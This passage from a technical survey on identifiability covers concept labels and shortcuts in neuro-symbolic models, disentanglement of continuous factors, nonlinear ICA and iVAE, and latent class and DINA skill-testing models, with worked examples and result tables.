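Here σ is the noise in the labels, *p* is the number of features computed from each variable, and *K* depends on how correlated the variables are. *E*, the error allowed in the regression weights, must be at most half the size of the true weights. The number of concepts matters little because it appears only inside a logarithm. With one feature per variable and a 5 per cent risk of failure, going from 10 concepts to 100 requires about 40 per cent more labelled examples.

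The proof requires features of different variables to have correlations below about 0.07, a condition that few real datasets would meet. In experiments, the method also worked with much stronger correlations. The table shows the share of concepts that the method's linear version matched to the wrong variable, for representations from three learning methods. The last column gives *R*², the share of a concept's variation that the matched variable explains.

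| Data and representation | 10 labels | 20 labels | 100 labels | 1,000 labels | *R*² with 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, DMS-VAE | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Synthetic, iVAE | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Rendered objects, CITRIS-VAE | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Rendered objects, iVAE | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.48 |

On the synthetic data, 20 labels were enough for one representation, while the other needed about 1,000. Even with 10,000 labels and every concept matched correctly, the second representation explained only 28 per cent of the variation. Labels can show which concept a variable represents, but they can't add information that the variable lacks.

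### One labelled example per concept

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use labels during training instead of afterwards. Their network *f* turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The prototype *m_c* of a concept value is the average embedding of its labelled examples, and the model classifies a new image by its distance to each prototype:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-\lVert f(x) - m_c \rVert^2)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(-\lVert f(x) - m_{c'} \rVert^2)}.$$

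With a single labelled 7, the prototype is that image's own embedding, so the model classifies the image as a 7. Andolfi and Giunchiglia then assume separability: all images of a digit lie closest to the same prototype, and different digits have different prototypes. The model must then classify every other 7 as a 7 too. Under this assumption, one label per digit removes as many shortcuts as labelling every image would. He and Li made a similar assumption, that the network already groups images by symbol.

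On the addition task that never pairs an even digit with an odd one, using prototypes with one label per digit raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 0.04 to 0.96. Pre-training an ordinary extractor on the same labelled images and altered copies of them gave only 0.55. On Kand-Logic, a task about patterns of coloured shapes, pre-training reached 0.91 and prototypes 0.94, so most of the gain there came from the labels.

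Separability is less plausible for real scenes. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 126 BDD-OIA driving images with all 21 concepts, and concept F1 rose only from 0.08 to 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Separability can also fail on simple images. When they left one Kand-Logic concept without a label, concept F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.65. If separability had held, the missing label would not have mattered, because only one prototype would have been left for the unlabelled concept.

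*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* introduces Soft-PNet, a method that does not need a new training loss for each set of rules. It stores concept combinations that fit the label, weights them by how well they match the prototypes, and trains the network towards the weighted average. On the same addition task, it classified 96.4 per cent of digits correctly over ten runs, compared with 27 per cent for an earlier method without prototypes. In the same experiments, Andolfi and Giunchiglia's method with Semantic Loss averaged 85.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 17, below the 98 per cent they had reported. With one example per digit, some runs evidently still end in a shortcut.

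The paper also tests which parts of Soft-PNet matter on small sudoku boards, where the labels only mark each board as valid or invalid. Removing the prototypes lowered digit accuracy from 98.6 to 90.0 per cent. An accuracy of 90.0 per cent is too high for a model trained without concept labels, because all 24 ways of renaming the four digits keep a valid board valid. This variant probably still learned from the labelled examples in another part of training.

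### Labels from vision-language models

Vision-language models, which relate images to text, can label concepts without human annotators. This assumes that the model uses a concept's name the same way the user does and can recognise the concept in the user's images. Debole and colleagues compared labels from three such models with human annotations on rendered objects, celebrity faces and birds. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

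| Labelling model | Rendered objects | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.58, 0.65 | 0.53, 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18, 0.64 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.97, 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.92, 0.66 |

The models did worst on simple coloured shapes, perhaps because their training data contained few synthetic images. Debole and colleagues chose small models to limit the cost, and all three are now old, so current models may make far fewer errors.

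Models with poor concepts often still predicted labels accurately. On the rendered objects, a label-free concept bottleneck model trained with CLIP had a label F1 of 0.96, close to the 0.99 of a model trained on human annotations. Its concept score, the area under the ROC curve, was only 0.31, while the model trained on annotations scored 0.99. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the paper doesn't explain why some scores are lower, so the exact figure is hard to interpret.

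Better labels alone would not prevent leakage. Debole and colleagues measured leakage by predicting the label from the concepts least related to that label, and checking how much better the learned concepts predicted it than the true ones. The model trained on human annotations of faces had a leakage score of 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1.

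## Disentangling continuous factors

Once a network has separated the concepts, only a few labels are needed to tell which concept is which. Disentanglement researchers have tried to train such networks from unlabeled images alone. Most of their work concerns continuous factors, such as an object's size or brightness. For such factors, the wrong solutions form a continuum and cannot be counted.

### Rotating two Gaussian factors

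Suppose each image shows a grey disc that varies only in two independent factors, its size *z*₁ and its brightness *z*₂. We measure both in standard deviations from the average and assume each has a standard Gaussian distribution. A decoder *f* turns the factors into an image, *x* = *f*(*z*₁, *z*₂), and different factor values always give different images. A model receives only the images and has to find both the decoder and the factors.

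A second model could use these variables instead:

$$z_1' = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

They are the true factors rotated by 45 degrees. The joint density of two independent standard Gaussians is

$$p(z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\exp\!\left(-\frac{z_1^2 + z_2^2}{2}\right),$$

which depends only on the distance from the origin. A rotation preserves that distance, so the new variables are also independent standard Gaussians. The second model's decoder first rotates them back and then applies *f*. It produces the same images with the same frequencies, and no amount of unlabelled data can tell the two models apart. But raising *z*₁′ by one unit makes the disc 0.71 units larger and 0.71 units dimmer, so the variable represents neither size nor brightness.

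Statisticians met this problem long ago in factor analysis, where the decoder is linear, and they call it factor rotation. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that it arises because Gaussian data contain no information beyond their means and covariances. With two factors and two observed variables, there are two variances and one covariance but four unknown entries in the mixing matrix, so the angle of rotation remains undetermined.

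Linear independent component analysis avoids the problem by assuming that the factors are not Gaussian. For example, two independent uniform factors fill a square. Rotating them by 45 degrees turns the square into a diamond, and the new variables are no longer independent, because one must be near zero when the other is near its extreme. If the factors can have any independent non-Gaussian distributions, the only remaining ambiguities are their order and scale.

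### Why independence isn't enough for nonlinear decoders

The decoders in modern models are neural networks, which are nonlinear, and non-Gaussian factors then don't help. We can convert any continuous factor into a Gaussian by replacing each value with the Gaussian value that has the same rank. If *F* converts each factor to its rank between 0 and 1, and Φ does the same for a standard Gaussian, then

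$$T = F^{-1} \circ \Phi \circ R \circ \Phi^{-1} \circ F$$

converts the factors to Gaussians, rotates them by *R* and converts them back. The new variables are independent and have the original distributions, but each depends on both true factors. A nonlinear decoder can absorb *T* just as a linear one absorbs a rotation.

An older construction, which Hyvärinen and colleagues attribute to Darmois in 1952, shows how little independence requires. Given any two variables *x*₁ and *x*₂, it defines a third:

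$$g(\xi_1, \xi_2) = P(x_2 < \xi_2 \mid x_1 = \xi_1).$$

If *x*₁ is a person's height and *x*₂ their weight, *g* is the share of people of the same height who weigh less. This share is uniformly distributed at every height, so it is independent of height. The two independent factors behind the data could therefore be height and this share, or, by the same argument, weight and the share of people of the same weight who are shorter.

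Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted, and constructed families of them. According to Hyvärinen's *Publications* page, the 1999 journal version showed that the solution is "highly non-unique" when the data have no temporal structure, and proposed an identifiable variant that strongly restricts the nonlinearity.

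### The impossibility theorem and 12,600 models

Machine-learning researchers took up the problem again with variational autoencoders. In these models, an encoder maps each image to a distribution over hidden variables, and a decoder rebuilds the image from those variables. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps the encoder's distribution close to a chosen one, usually a standard Gaussian. Several variants also encouraged the hidden variables to be independent, in the hope that they would match the true factors.

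Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this can't work in general. For two or more independent factors with a density, there are infinitely many one-to-one maps *T* that preserve the joint distribution and satisfy

$$\frac{\partial T_i(z)}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i, j$$

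almost everywhere, so that every new variable depends on every old one. Images generated from *z* and images generated from *T*(*z*) have the same distribution. A method that sees only images learns the same representation in both cases, and that representation can't be disentangled with respect to both sets of factors.

The theorem requires a density, so it doesn't cover discrete concepts such as digits. It also rules out only success across all generative models, so a method may still succeed on data that suit its inductive biases. Locatello and colleagues tested whether existing methods did so.

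Locatello et al. (2019) trained 12,600 models, using six kinds of variational autoencoder on seven image datasets with known factors, with six regularisation strengths per method and 50 random seeds per setting. They scored how well each model separated the factors using six different measures. On average, the choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variance in the scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59 per cent, and the random seed accounted for the rest. In many cases, a model with a poor setting scored higher than one with a good setting because of the random seed.

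This would matter less if someone could recognise the lucky runs without labels, but reconstruction error and other quantities that need no labels didn't clearly correlate with the scores. The researchers also tested whether settings chosen on one dataset worked on others. The chosen settings did at least as well as a randomly selected model in 80.7 per cent of trials when the dataset and measure stayed the same, and in 59.3 per cent when only the dataset changed. When both changed, the figure was 54.9 per cent, little better than chance.

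The extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the measures differ systematically and don't always count the same representations as disentangled. Neither version found that higher scores reliably reduced the number of examples needed to learn a later task. These results come from one generation of autoencoders trained on simple images, but the theorem does not depend on the method. Later theoretical work has mostly looked for additional information or restrictions that would make the factors identifiable.

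### From counting solutions to classifying them

For a shortcut, we can list the maps α that leave every label unchanged. Xi and Bloem-Reddy define the corresponding object for continuous factors, the indeterminacy set. It contains every transformation of the hidden variables that leads from one model to another with the same distribution of observations. A transformation has to pass two tests to belong to it:

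$$\mathcal{A}(\text{model}) = \mathcal{A}(\mathcal{F}) \cap \mathcal{A}(\mathcal{P}).$$

𝒜(ℱ) contains the transformations that turn one permitted decoder into another, and 𝒜(𝒫) contains those that turn one permitted distribution of the factors into another. Restricting either the decoders or the distributions makes the corresponding set smaller.

In factor analysis, the decoder is linear and the factors have a fixed standard Gaussian distribution, so the factors can be identified only up to rotations and reflections. Rescaling a factor is ruled out because it would change the factor's variance. Linear independent component analysis learns the factors' distributions, so it allows rescaling. Learning the distributions adds harmless solutions here, much as learning the rules does in a concept bottleneck model.

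For the disc with an unrestricted decoder, the set of solutions includes far more than the rotations. The angle of rotation can vary with distance from the origin, and any smooth function from distance to angle gives another solution. The kinds of transformation that remain matter more than their number. An infinite set keeps the factors separate if it contains only reorderings and rescalings of individual factors, but even one transformation that mixes size with brightness would break that separation.

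Discrete concepts don't have a continuum of equivalent solutions, because they can't be rotated by a small angle. If we record only whether each of two Gaussian factors is above or below zero, the plane divides into four quadrants. Only eight rotations and reflections about the origin map whole quadrants onto whole quadrants, while the others spread images from one quadrant across two or more. These eight are the ways of reordering and flipping two bits, and they are the same eight that have the intended semantics in the XOR task.

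The decoders here must be one-to-one, a property that a reconstruction objective also achieves in the theory of shortcuts. This requirement reduces the number of solutions for discrete concepts, but continuous factors have infinitely many solutions with or without it. It does not ensure the right names in either setting. In the driving task, reconstruction leaves six solutions. One is correct, one swaps "pedestrian" and "red light", and the other four mix the two concepts in ways that renaming cannot undo.

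Whether a remaining transformation does harm depends on how the model is used. Suppose two laboratories fit equally good models to the same images, and each raises its first variable by one unit and decodes the result. Xi and Bloem-Reddy show that the laboratories are guaranteed to get the same picture, for any variable and starting point, only if their hidden variables differ by a constant shift. Even a separate nonlinear rescaling of each factor would break this guarantee. But a test of whether an observed variable is independent of a factor has the same result after any such rescaling. Intervening on a concept resembles changing a variable and decoding the result, so it requires more than separated factors.

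### A label that makes the count finite

We can combine the two theories by adding a label to the Gaussian example. Suppose each image of a disc is labelled with the sum of its factors, *y* = *z*₁ + *z*₂, and the model has to use this rule. We look for smooth, invertible maps *T* that preserve both the Gaussian distribution and the sum.

It helps to change coordinates to the sum *s* = *z*₁ + *z*₂ and the difference *d* = *z*₁ − *z*₂. For Gaussian factors these are independent, so *d* has the same Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2, at every value of *s*. Since *T* keeps the sum, it must have the form

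$$T(s, d) = (s,\, h(s, d)).$$

For each fixed *s*, the function *h* maps the line of possible differences onto itself, continuously and one-to-one, so it either always increases or always decreases. It must also preserve the Gaussian distribution of *d*. If *h* increases, it must keep every quantile in place, so *h* = *d*. If it decreases, it must swap the upper and lower quantiles, so *h* = −*d*. Because *h* is smooth, it can't jump between *d* for some sums and −*d* for others.

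The two remaining maps are the identity and one that reverses the sign of the difference, which swaps *z*₁ and *z*₂. This matches the discrete case, where a model that must predict the sum of two bits and also reconstruct the image has the same two solutions.

This argument relies heavily on smoothness. A map that swaps the factors only when their sum is positive also preserves the distribution and the label, but it jumps where the sum is zero. A real network can approximate the jump with a steep transition. If it switches from one solution to the other as the sum goes from 0 to 0.01, only about 0.3 per cent of images fall in the transition. Such a model fits almost perfectly, even though its first variable represents size for some discs and brightness for others.

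Other weights in the label also leave exactly one alternative, but not always a harmless one.

| Label | The only alternative to the identity | Does it keep the factors apart? |
|---|---|---|
| *z*₁ | (*z*₁, −*z*₂) | yes, it reverses the sign of one factor |
| *z*₁ + *z*₂ | (*z*₂, *z*₁) | yes, it swaps the factors |
| *z*₁ + 2*z*₂ | (−0.6*z*₁ + 0.8*z*₂, 0.8*z*₁ + 0.6*z*₂) | no, each new variable depends on both |

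The last row can be checked by adding the first new variable to twice the second, which gives *z*₁ + 2*z*₂ again. All three rows have the same number of alternatives, so a small count alone doesn't show that the factors are separate.

With three factors and their sum as the label, the count is infinite again. The label fixes one direction in three-dimensional space, and the factors can rotate around it. A turn of 60 degrees gives

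$$z_1' = \tfrac{2z_1 - z_2 + 2z_3}{3}, \quad z_2' = \tfrac{2z_1 + 2z_2 - z_3}{3}, \quad z_3' = \tfrac{-z_1 + 2z_2 + 2z_3}{3}.$$

The new variables are independent standard Gaussians with the same sum as before, but each depends on all three factors. Rotating by any other angle also preserves the sum and the distribution, even if the angle varies smoothly with the sum. Only rotations of 0, 120 and 240 degrees reorder the factors without mixing them. If the factors are instead three bits, and the task requires their sum and reconstruction, there are 3! × 3! = 36 solutions, of which six are reorderings. Most solutions therefore mix the concepts here too, but there are finitely many of them.

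A second linear label that isn't a multiple of the first would leave only one free direction, and so two solutions. In general, *n* Gaussian factors need *n* − 1 linearly independent labels. This assumes that the model has to add its variables. If it learns the rule instead, any transformation *T* is acceptable again, because the inference layer can undo *T* before it adds.

### Auxiliary variables that shift the factors

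An auxiliary variable, written *u*, is a less direct kind of label. The distribution of the factors must vary with *u*, but the factors need not determine *u*. Suppose the discs come from several factories and each image is labelled with its factory. Factory A's discs have standard Gaussian factors, while factory B's have the same spread but a different mean, μ.

First suppose that the model knows both distributions in advance. A transformation now has to preserve both. A smooth map stretches or compresses the space around each point, which changes the two densities by the same factor, so this factor cancels in their ratio:

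$$\frac{p_B(T(z))}{p_A(T(z))} = \frac{p_B(z)}{p_A(z)} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mu \cdot T(z) = \mu \cdot z.$$

The second equation follows because the logarithm of the ratio is μ · *z* minus a constant. So if factory B makes larger discs of the same average brightness, size is determined and only the sign of brightness is ambiguous. If its discs are larger and brighter by equal amounts, the sum of the two factors is determined, which again leaves the identity and the swap. A third factory whose average differs in another direction leaves only the identity. Xi and Bloem-Reddy prove a general version for exponential families, a broad class of distributions that includes the Gaussian. If the distributions are fixed and enough environments have sufficiently different parameters, the hidden variables are unique even with an arbitrary one-to-one decoder.

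Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, treat the harder case in which the model has to learn the distributions. Their model, iVAE, assumes that the factors are independent given *u* and that each has an exponential-family distribution whose parameters depend on *u*. In the simplest case, the true factors *z*\* and the learned ones *z* then satisfy

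$$\big(t_1^*(z_1^*), \dots, t_n^*(z_n^*)\big) = A\,\big(t_1(z_1), \dots, t_n(z_n)\big)$$

up to a constant shift. Here *A* is an invertible matrix, and each function *t* is a sufficient statistic, the quantity through which *u* affects that factor. For a shift in the average it is *z* itself, and for a change in spread it is *z*². If there are *K* statistics in all, the theorem needs *K* + 1 values of *u* whose parameters differ in linearly independent ways. Two Gaussian factors with changing averages and spreads have four statistics, so they need at least five factories.

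The matrix *A* can still mix the factors. If only the averages change, a model rotated by 45 degrees can describe factory B's larger discs as a shift of 0.71 in each of its two variables, and it fits just as well. A change in spread can rule out this rotation. Suppose the variance of size is 4 in factory B while that of brightness is still 1. The rotated variables then have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, but the model requires them to be independent within each factory. If both variances rose to 4, the covariance would be zero and the rotated model would still fit. Hyvärinen and colleagues also point out that when only the spread changes, the guarantee may cover only the square of each factor. The model could then give the same value to a disc well below the average size and one well above it.

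Time can serve as the auxiliary variable *u*. In a recording whose statistics change, *u* is the segment number, and every segment adds its own independence constraints. Dependence between successive moments also helps. Suppose size changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 between successive frames, and brightness changes quickly, with a correlation of 0.1. After a 45-degree rotation, one variable has a correlation of (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.4 with the previous value of the other, which shows that the factors are mixed. The result would be zero for two Gaussian factors with equal frame-to-frame correlations, so an early proof of this kind required every factor to have a different pattern over time.

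Extra tasks are the shortcut remedy most similar to auxiliary variables, since both add an observed variable that depends on the concepts. But an extra task constrains the concepts through a rule, while an auxiliary variable does so through their frequencies, which the shortcut count ignores. In two-bit XOR with a shared extractor, an extractor that flips both bits still gets every label right. If 70 per cent of the bits were known to be 0, the flip would be detectable because the extractor would output 0 only 30 per cent of the time. An entropy term wouldn't detect it, because it only rewards using all values equally, and flipping the bits doesn't change how equally they are used. Nor would a model that learned the frequencies from the data, since it could learn 30 per cent to match the flipped bits.

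### Pairs that share a factor

Pairs of images can also provide extra information. Two photographs may show the same disc under different lighting, so that its size is the same in both but its brightness differs. Nobody has to label the disc's size. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello et al., 2020) develops this approach.

In the Gaussian example, suppose the model has to give its first variable the same value in both images. Then

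$$T_1(z_1, z_2) = T_1(z_1, \tilde z_2) \quad \text{for all } z_2, \tilde z_2,$$

where the tilde marks the brightness in the second image. *T*₁ can therefore depend only on size, and since it has to preserve the Gaussian distribution, it equals *z*₁ or −*z*₁. The argument used for the label then shows that the second variable is *z*₂ or −*z*₂. Four maps remain, and none of them mixes the factors.

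Adding a third factor, such as the disc's position, brings back the rotations if the pairs share only size, because brightness and position can still mix. Varying which factors the pairs share solves this. If some pairs share size and brightness and others share size and position, the variable common to both patterns can depend only on size. The other two variables can then each depend only on size and one other factor, and requiring independence removes size from them. This leaves eight maps, which differ only in signs. The model must be given the pattern for each pair or infer it from the data.

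Xi and Bloem-Reddy analyse a related setting in which two observations, such as an image and its caption, share all their hidden variables. A transformation must then be compatible with both decoders. If the decoders permitted for the simpler observation are restricted enough to determine the hidden variables, the decoder for the more complex one can be almost arbitrary.

Pairs resemble concept labels, except that they only mark two digits as the same, without identifying them as 7s, for example. For discrete concepts, such pairs would stop an extractor from reading neat and untidy 7s differently, but they would not determine which group is 7. An extractor that flips every bit still satisfies all of them. One labelled example per concept would identify the groups. With continuous factors, a few labelled images can similarly determine which of the four sign combinations is correct, but a model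 with learned distributions may also have rescaled each factor nonlinearly, and recovering the whole rescaling curve takes more labels.

### Tasks that each use few factors

Several labels can identify the factors even when the model learns its own rules, if the rules are simple enough. Suppose there are many tasks and each label is a weighted sum of the factors. With one row of weights per task, a second model that predicts all the labels must satisfy

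$$W' \, T(z) = W z.$$

If the tasks are varied enough for the labels to determine *z*, then *T* must be linear. This rules out the twists but not the rotations, because the weights can rotate along with the factors.

A preference for few non-zero weights may remove the rotations too, but only if each real task depends on only a few of the true factors. If one task is to predict size and another to predict brightness, the true factors need two non-zero weights in total, while factors rotated by 45 degrees need four. If the two labels are instead size plus brightness and size minus brightness, the true factors need four weights and the rotated ones need two, so the same preference leads to the wrong solution.

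Variety among the tasks also matters. Suppose there are three factors and many tasks that each use two of them, with different weights, so that every pair occurs. The weights of the tasks that use factors 1 and 2 span a plane. A model can describe all these tasks with two non-zero weights each only if it maps that plane onto a plane spanned by two of its own axes. The same holds for the tasks that use factors 1 and 3. The two planes meet along the axis of factor 1, so this axis must also map to one of the model's axes. Each factor then corresponds to a single learned variable, up to order and scale. Lachapelle and co-authors developed the idea that each task uses only a few factors in a 2023 paper.

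The counterpart for shortcuts is multi-task learning, and Marconato and colleagues cite work in representation learning where it provably leads to identifiability. The parallel is close when the rules are given, because each further task removes solutions. It is weaker for concept bottleneck models, which can learn a new rule for every task. In the argument above, the restriction to sparse, linear rules separates the factors, and the tasks only supply the rules it applies to.

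### Restricted decoders

The last approach needs no extra observations. It limits the decoder so that it can't absorb a rotation. Xi and Bloem-Reddy give an example with as many observed variables as factors:

$$x_1 = f_1(z_1), \qquad x_2 = f_2(z_1, z_2),$$

where *f*₁ increases with *z*₁, and *f*₂ increases with *z*₂. Only one increasing function turns the distribution of *z*₁ into that of *x*₁, since it has to match their quantiles. For each value of *x*₁, the same argument determines *f*₂. If the distribution of the factors is fixed in advance, the hidden variables are therefore unique. If the model learns the distributions of independent factors, a separate invertible transformation of each factor remains.

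Such triangular decoders can fit almost any continuous distribution, even when their variables are not the true factors. Suppose the observations are the two Gaussian factors, size and brightness, rotated by 45 degrees. The observations are then also independent standard Gaussians, so the triangular model fits perfectly by copying them, and each of its variables mixes size with brightness. The triangular restriction selects a unique solution from the continuum, but without any evidence that it is the right one. A neuro-symbolic predictor with a mistaken rule can fail in the same way.

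Other restrictions limit how the decoder can distort the latent space. One requires any small change in the factors to change the observations by an equal amount. This is too strict, because it makes the decoder's matrix of partial derivatives orthogonal everywhere, and Hyvärinen and colleagues show that the decoder must then be a rotation or reflection plus a shift. Researchers have therefore looked for looser conditions, such as requiring the decoder to be piecewise linear or each factor to affect only some of the observed variables. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf note in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) that without constraints on the model class, several families of spurious solutions fit the data perfectly.

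The corresponding remedy for shortcuts is to restrict the extractor's architecture. Processing each digit separately limits the map from images to concepts, whereas a triangular decoder limits the map from factors to observations. The first restriction is often easy to justify because a person can see that the two digits occupy different parts of the image. Size and brightness affect the same pixels, so dividing the image cannot separate them.

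### Digit addition with continuous factors

If the input does divide into parts, continuous factors become as easy to identify as digits. Suppose each input consists of two images of discs, the sizes *z* and *w* vary independently, and the label is their sum. A shared extractor *a* reads each image separately. With the rule given, it must satisfy

$$a(z) + a(w) = z + w,$$

or *a*(*z*) − *z* = *w* − *a*(*w*). The left side depends only on *z* and the right side only on *w*, so both equal a constant. Since the same function *a* appears on both sides, the constant is its own negative and must be zero. The extractor therefore reads every size correctly, and the argument uses neither the Gaussian distribution nor a decoder. With a separate extractor for each image, one could read every size too high by some amount and the other too low by the same amount.

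If the model also learns the rule, any one-to-one function *a* is acceptable, because the inference layer can undo it before adding. Continuous factors allow infinitely many such functions and digits only finitely many, but in both cases every solution has the intended semantics. For discrete concepts, the 2025 theorem of Bortolotti and colleagues guarantees that each learned variable matches one true variable, up to reordering the variables and a separate invertible change of each one. Nonlinear independent component analysis gives the same kind of guarantee.

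The assumptions behind the guarantee are different, however. Bortolotti and colleagues' theorem makes no assumption about how often concepts occur or whether they are independent, and it identifies the rule along with the concepts. They note that earlier work mostly identified real-valued representations, sometimes together with a linear inference layer. But their theorem requires labels that the concepts fully determine, and a task without joint shortcuts. Instead of such labels, iVAE needs an auxiliary variable that changes the distribution of the factors.

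iVAE's guarantee also assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit. Khemakhem and colleagues found that iVAE closely recovered the true hidden variables on synthetic data, while a model without an auxiliary variable did not. iVAE did less well in experiments by Fokkema and colleagues, where its variables explained less than half of the concepts' variation.

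## Discrete hidden variables in statistical models

The guarantees for continuous factors needed auxiliary variables, paired images or restricted decoders. Statisticians have also long worked with hidden variables that take only a few values, such as digits or the colors of a traffic light. Their models usually have no logical rule and no labels, so the only evidence about the hidden variables is how often observations occur together.

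### Renaming classes and attributes

In a mixture model, each observation comes from one of *K* hidden classes. For example, students who take a test might fall into *K* groups, each with its own chance of answering each question correctly. As in the factory example, we can number the groups in *K*! ways. Bayesian statisticians call the resulting problem label switching. *Folded Transport MCMC* (2026) describes how this gives the posterior distribution *K*! equivalent peaks, so researchers usually relabel their samples before interpreting them. If a sampler visited every peak equally often and researchers averaged the raw samples, all the groups would appear identical.

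Often the classes are combinations of *k* yes-or-no attributes. These combinations can be renumbered in (2ᵏ)! ways. Of these, *k*! × 2ᵏ only reorder the attributes or exchange "yes" and "no" in some of them, which is harmless if nobody has named the attributes in advance. That is 8 of the 24 renumberings for two attributes, and 48 of 40,320 for three. The other 16 for two attributes mix them, like the joint shortcut whose second bit is the XOR of the true ones. This mixing matters to someone who wants to know which skill a student lacks, but not to someone who only wants to sort students into four groups.

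Merging two classes, by contrast, usually changes the data. Suppose half the students answer everything correctly and half answer everything wrongly. A single merged class would answer each question correctly half the time, independently of the others, and would predict mixed results that no student has. Two classes can be merged without changing the data only if they behave identically. In that case, as Allman and colleagues point out, the data determine the sum of their proportions but not each proportion.

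### Three independent views

A latent class model assumes that a student's answers are independent of each other once we know the student's class. Two questions are not enough to identify such a model. Suppose two classes are equally large, and their chances of a correct answer are 0.9 and 0.1 on both questions. The model predicts that 41 per cent of students get both right, 41 per cent get both wrong, 9 per cent get only the first right, and 9 per cent get only the second right. A model in which the chances are 1 and 0 on the first question and 0.82 and 0.18 on the second predicts the same percentages. So we can't tell from the answers whether the first question sorts the students perfectly or makes errors 10 per cent of the time.

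A third question of the same kind removes the ambiguity. Joseph Kruskal proved the general condition, which Allman and colleagues apply to many models with hidden classes. For each of three views, list every class's probabilities for the possible answers. Let *I* be the largest number such that any *I* of these lists are linearly independent. With *r* classes, the parameters are identifiable up to renumbering if

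$$I_1 + I_2 + I_3 \ge 2r + 2.$$

With two classes that differ on all three questions, each *I* is 2, and 6 ≥ 6.

A single yes-or-no question can't have an *I* above 2, so with more than two classes we have to group several questions into each view. Allman and colleagues show that 2⌈log₂ *r*⌉ + 1 questions are enough for almost all parameter values, which makes five questions for four classes. Statisticians call this generic identifiability. The exceptions have zero volume in parameter space.

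A model can have fewer unknowns than equations and still lack a unique solution. Allman and colleagues cite a model with three classes and four questions, which has 14 unknowns and 15 freely varying answer frequencies. The distributions it can produce form a set of only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many parameter values fit the same data.

### Tests of skills

Skill-testing models are closer to neuro-symbolic predictors because they specify how the hidden variables produce the answers. A Q-matrix has a row for each test item and a column for each skill, with a 1 wherever the item needs the skill. To compute 3¼ − 1½, for example, a student must find a common denominator and borrow from the whole number.

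Suppose that students solve an item exactly when they have all the skills it needs. If the test is a single item that needs two skills, students with neither skill, only the first, or only the second all fail it. Three skill profiles therefore share the label "fail" and one has the label "pass", so 3³ × 1¹ = 27 remappings of the profiles preserve every answer, as with the driving rule. Adding items reduces this number.

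| Items in the test | Profiles with the same answers | Remappings that preserve the answers |
|---|---|---|
| One that needs both skills | neither, first only, second only | 27 |
| Also one that needs only the first | neither, second only | 4 |
| Also one that needs only the second | none | 1 |

The two single-skill items are enough without the joint one, and both are necessary. To distinguish a student who has only borrowing from one who has no skills, we need an item that only the first student solves, and that item must require borrowing and nothing else. Testers call a Q-matrix complete if every skill has a single-skill item.

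Real tests vary in how many single-skill items they have for each skill. *Identifiability of Partial-Mastery Cognitive Diagnostic Models* (2026) examines a widely used fraction-subtraction test with 20 items and 8 skills. Only three of the items require a single skill, so at least five skills have no single-skill item. An English grammar test with 28 items and 3 skills has at least three single-skill items for each skill.

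### Why noise requires more items

Real students slip and guess. The DINA model (short for "deterministic input, noisy 'and' gate") gives each item *j* a slipping probability *s* and a guessing probability *g*:

$$P(\text{item } j \text{ correct}) = \begin{cases} 1 - s_j & \text{if the student has every skill it needs,} \\ g_j & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, proved exactly when the answers determine the slipping and guessing rates and the proportion of students with each skill profile. They assume that the Q-matrix is known, that every profile occurs, and that having the skills always improves the chance of success. The model is identifiable if and only if the Q-matrix meets three conditions:

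- Every skill has a single-skill item.
- Every skill appears in at least three items.
- After we set aside one single-skill item for each skill, no two skills appear in exactly the same remaining items.

The count for the noiseless case already implies the need for single-skill items. The other conditions are necessary because the model also has to learn the error rates. Suppose half the students solve an item that needs one skill. This could mean that half have the skill and nobody makes errors, or that two thirds have it, with a slipping rate of 30 per cent and a guessing rate of 10 per cent. A test of a single skill is a latent class model with two classes, which needs three views, and this is why three items are required.

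The last condition is less obvious. Gu and Xu consider a ten-item test with one item for each of two skills and eight items that need both. Each skill appears in nine items, yet infinitely many parameter values fit equally well. In their example, every slipping and guessing rate is 20 per cent. We can construct an exact alternative:

| | True model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Students with neither skill | 10% | 10% |
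| Students with only the first | 30% | 40% |
| Students with only the second | 40% | 30% |
| Students with both | 20% | 20% |
| Guessing rate, first single-skill item | 20% | 5% |
| Guessing rate, second single-skill item | 20% | 32% |

With all other rates unchanged, both models predict the same frequency for every pattern of ten answers. The eight joint items distinguish people who have both skills from everyone else, but they don't distinguish the other three profiles from each other. Only the remaining two items do that, and two are too few to identify the model.

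The table below gives the smallest number of items that allows identifiability, first without errors and then under the DINA conditions. The last column gives the bound of Allman and colleagues for a latent class model with 2ᵏ classes and no Q-matrix.

| Skills | No errors | DINA model | Unrestricted latent classes (sufficient, for almost all parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
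| 4 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| 8 | 8 | 12 | 17 |

A noiseless count of one remapping therefore doesn't guarantee that a noisy version of the same test is identifiable.

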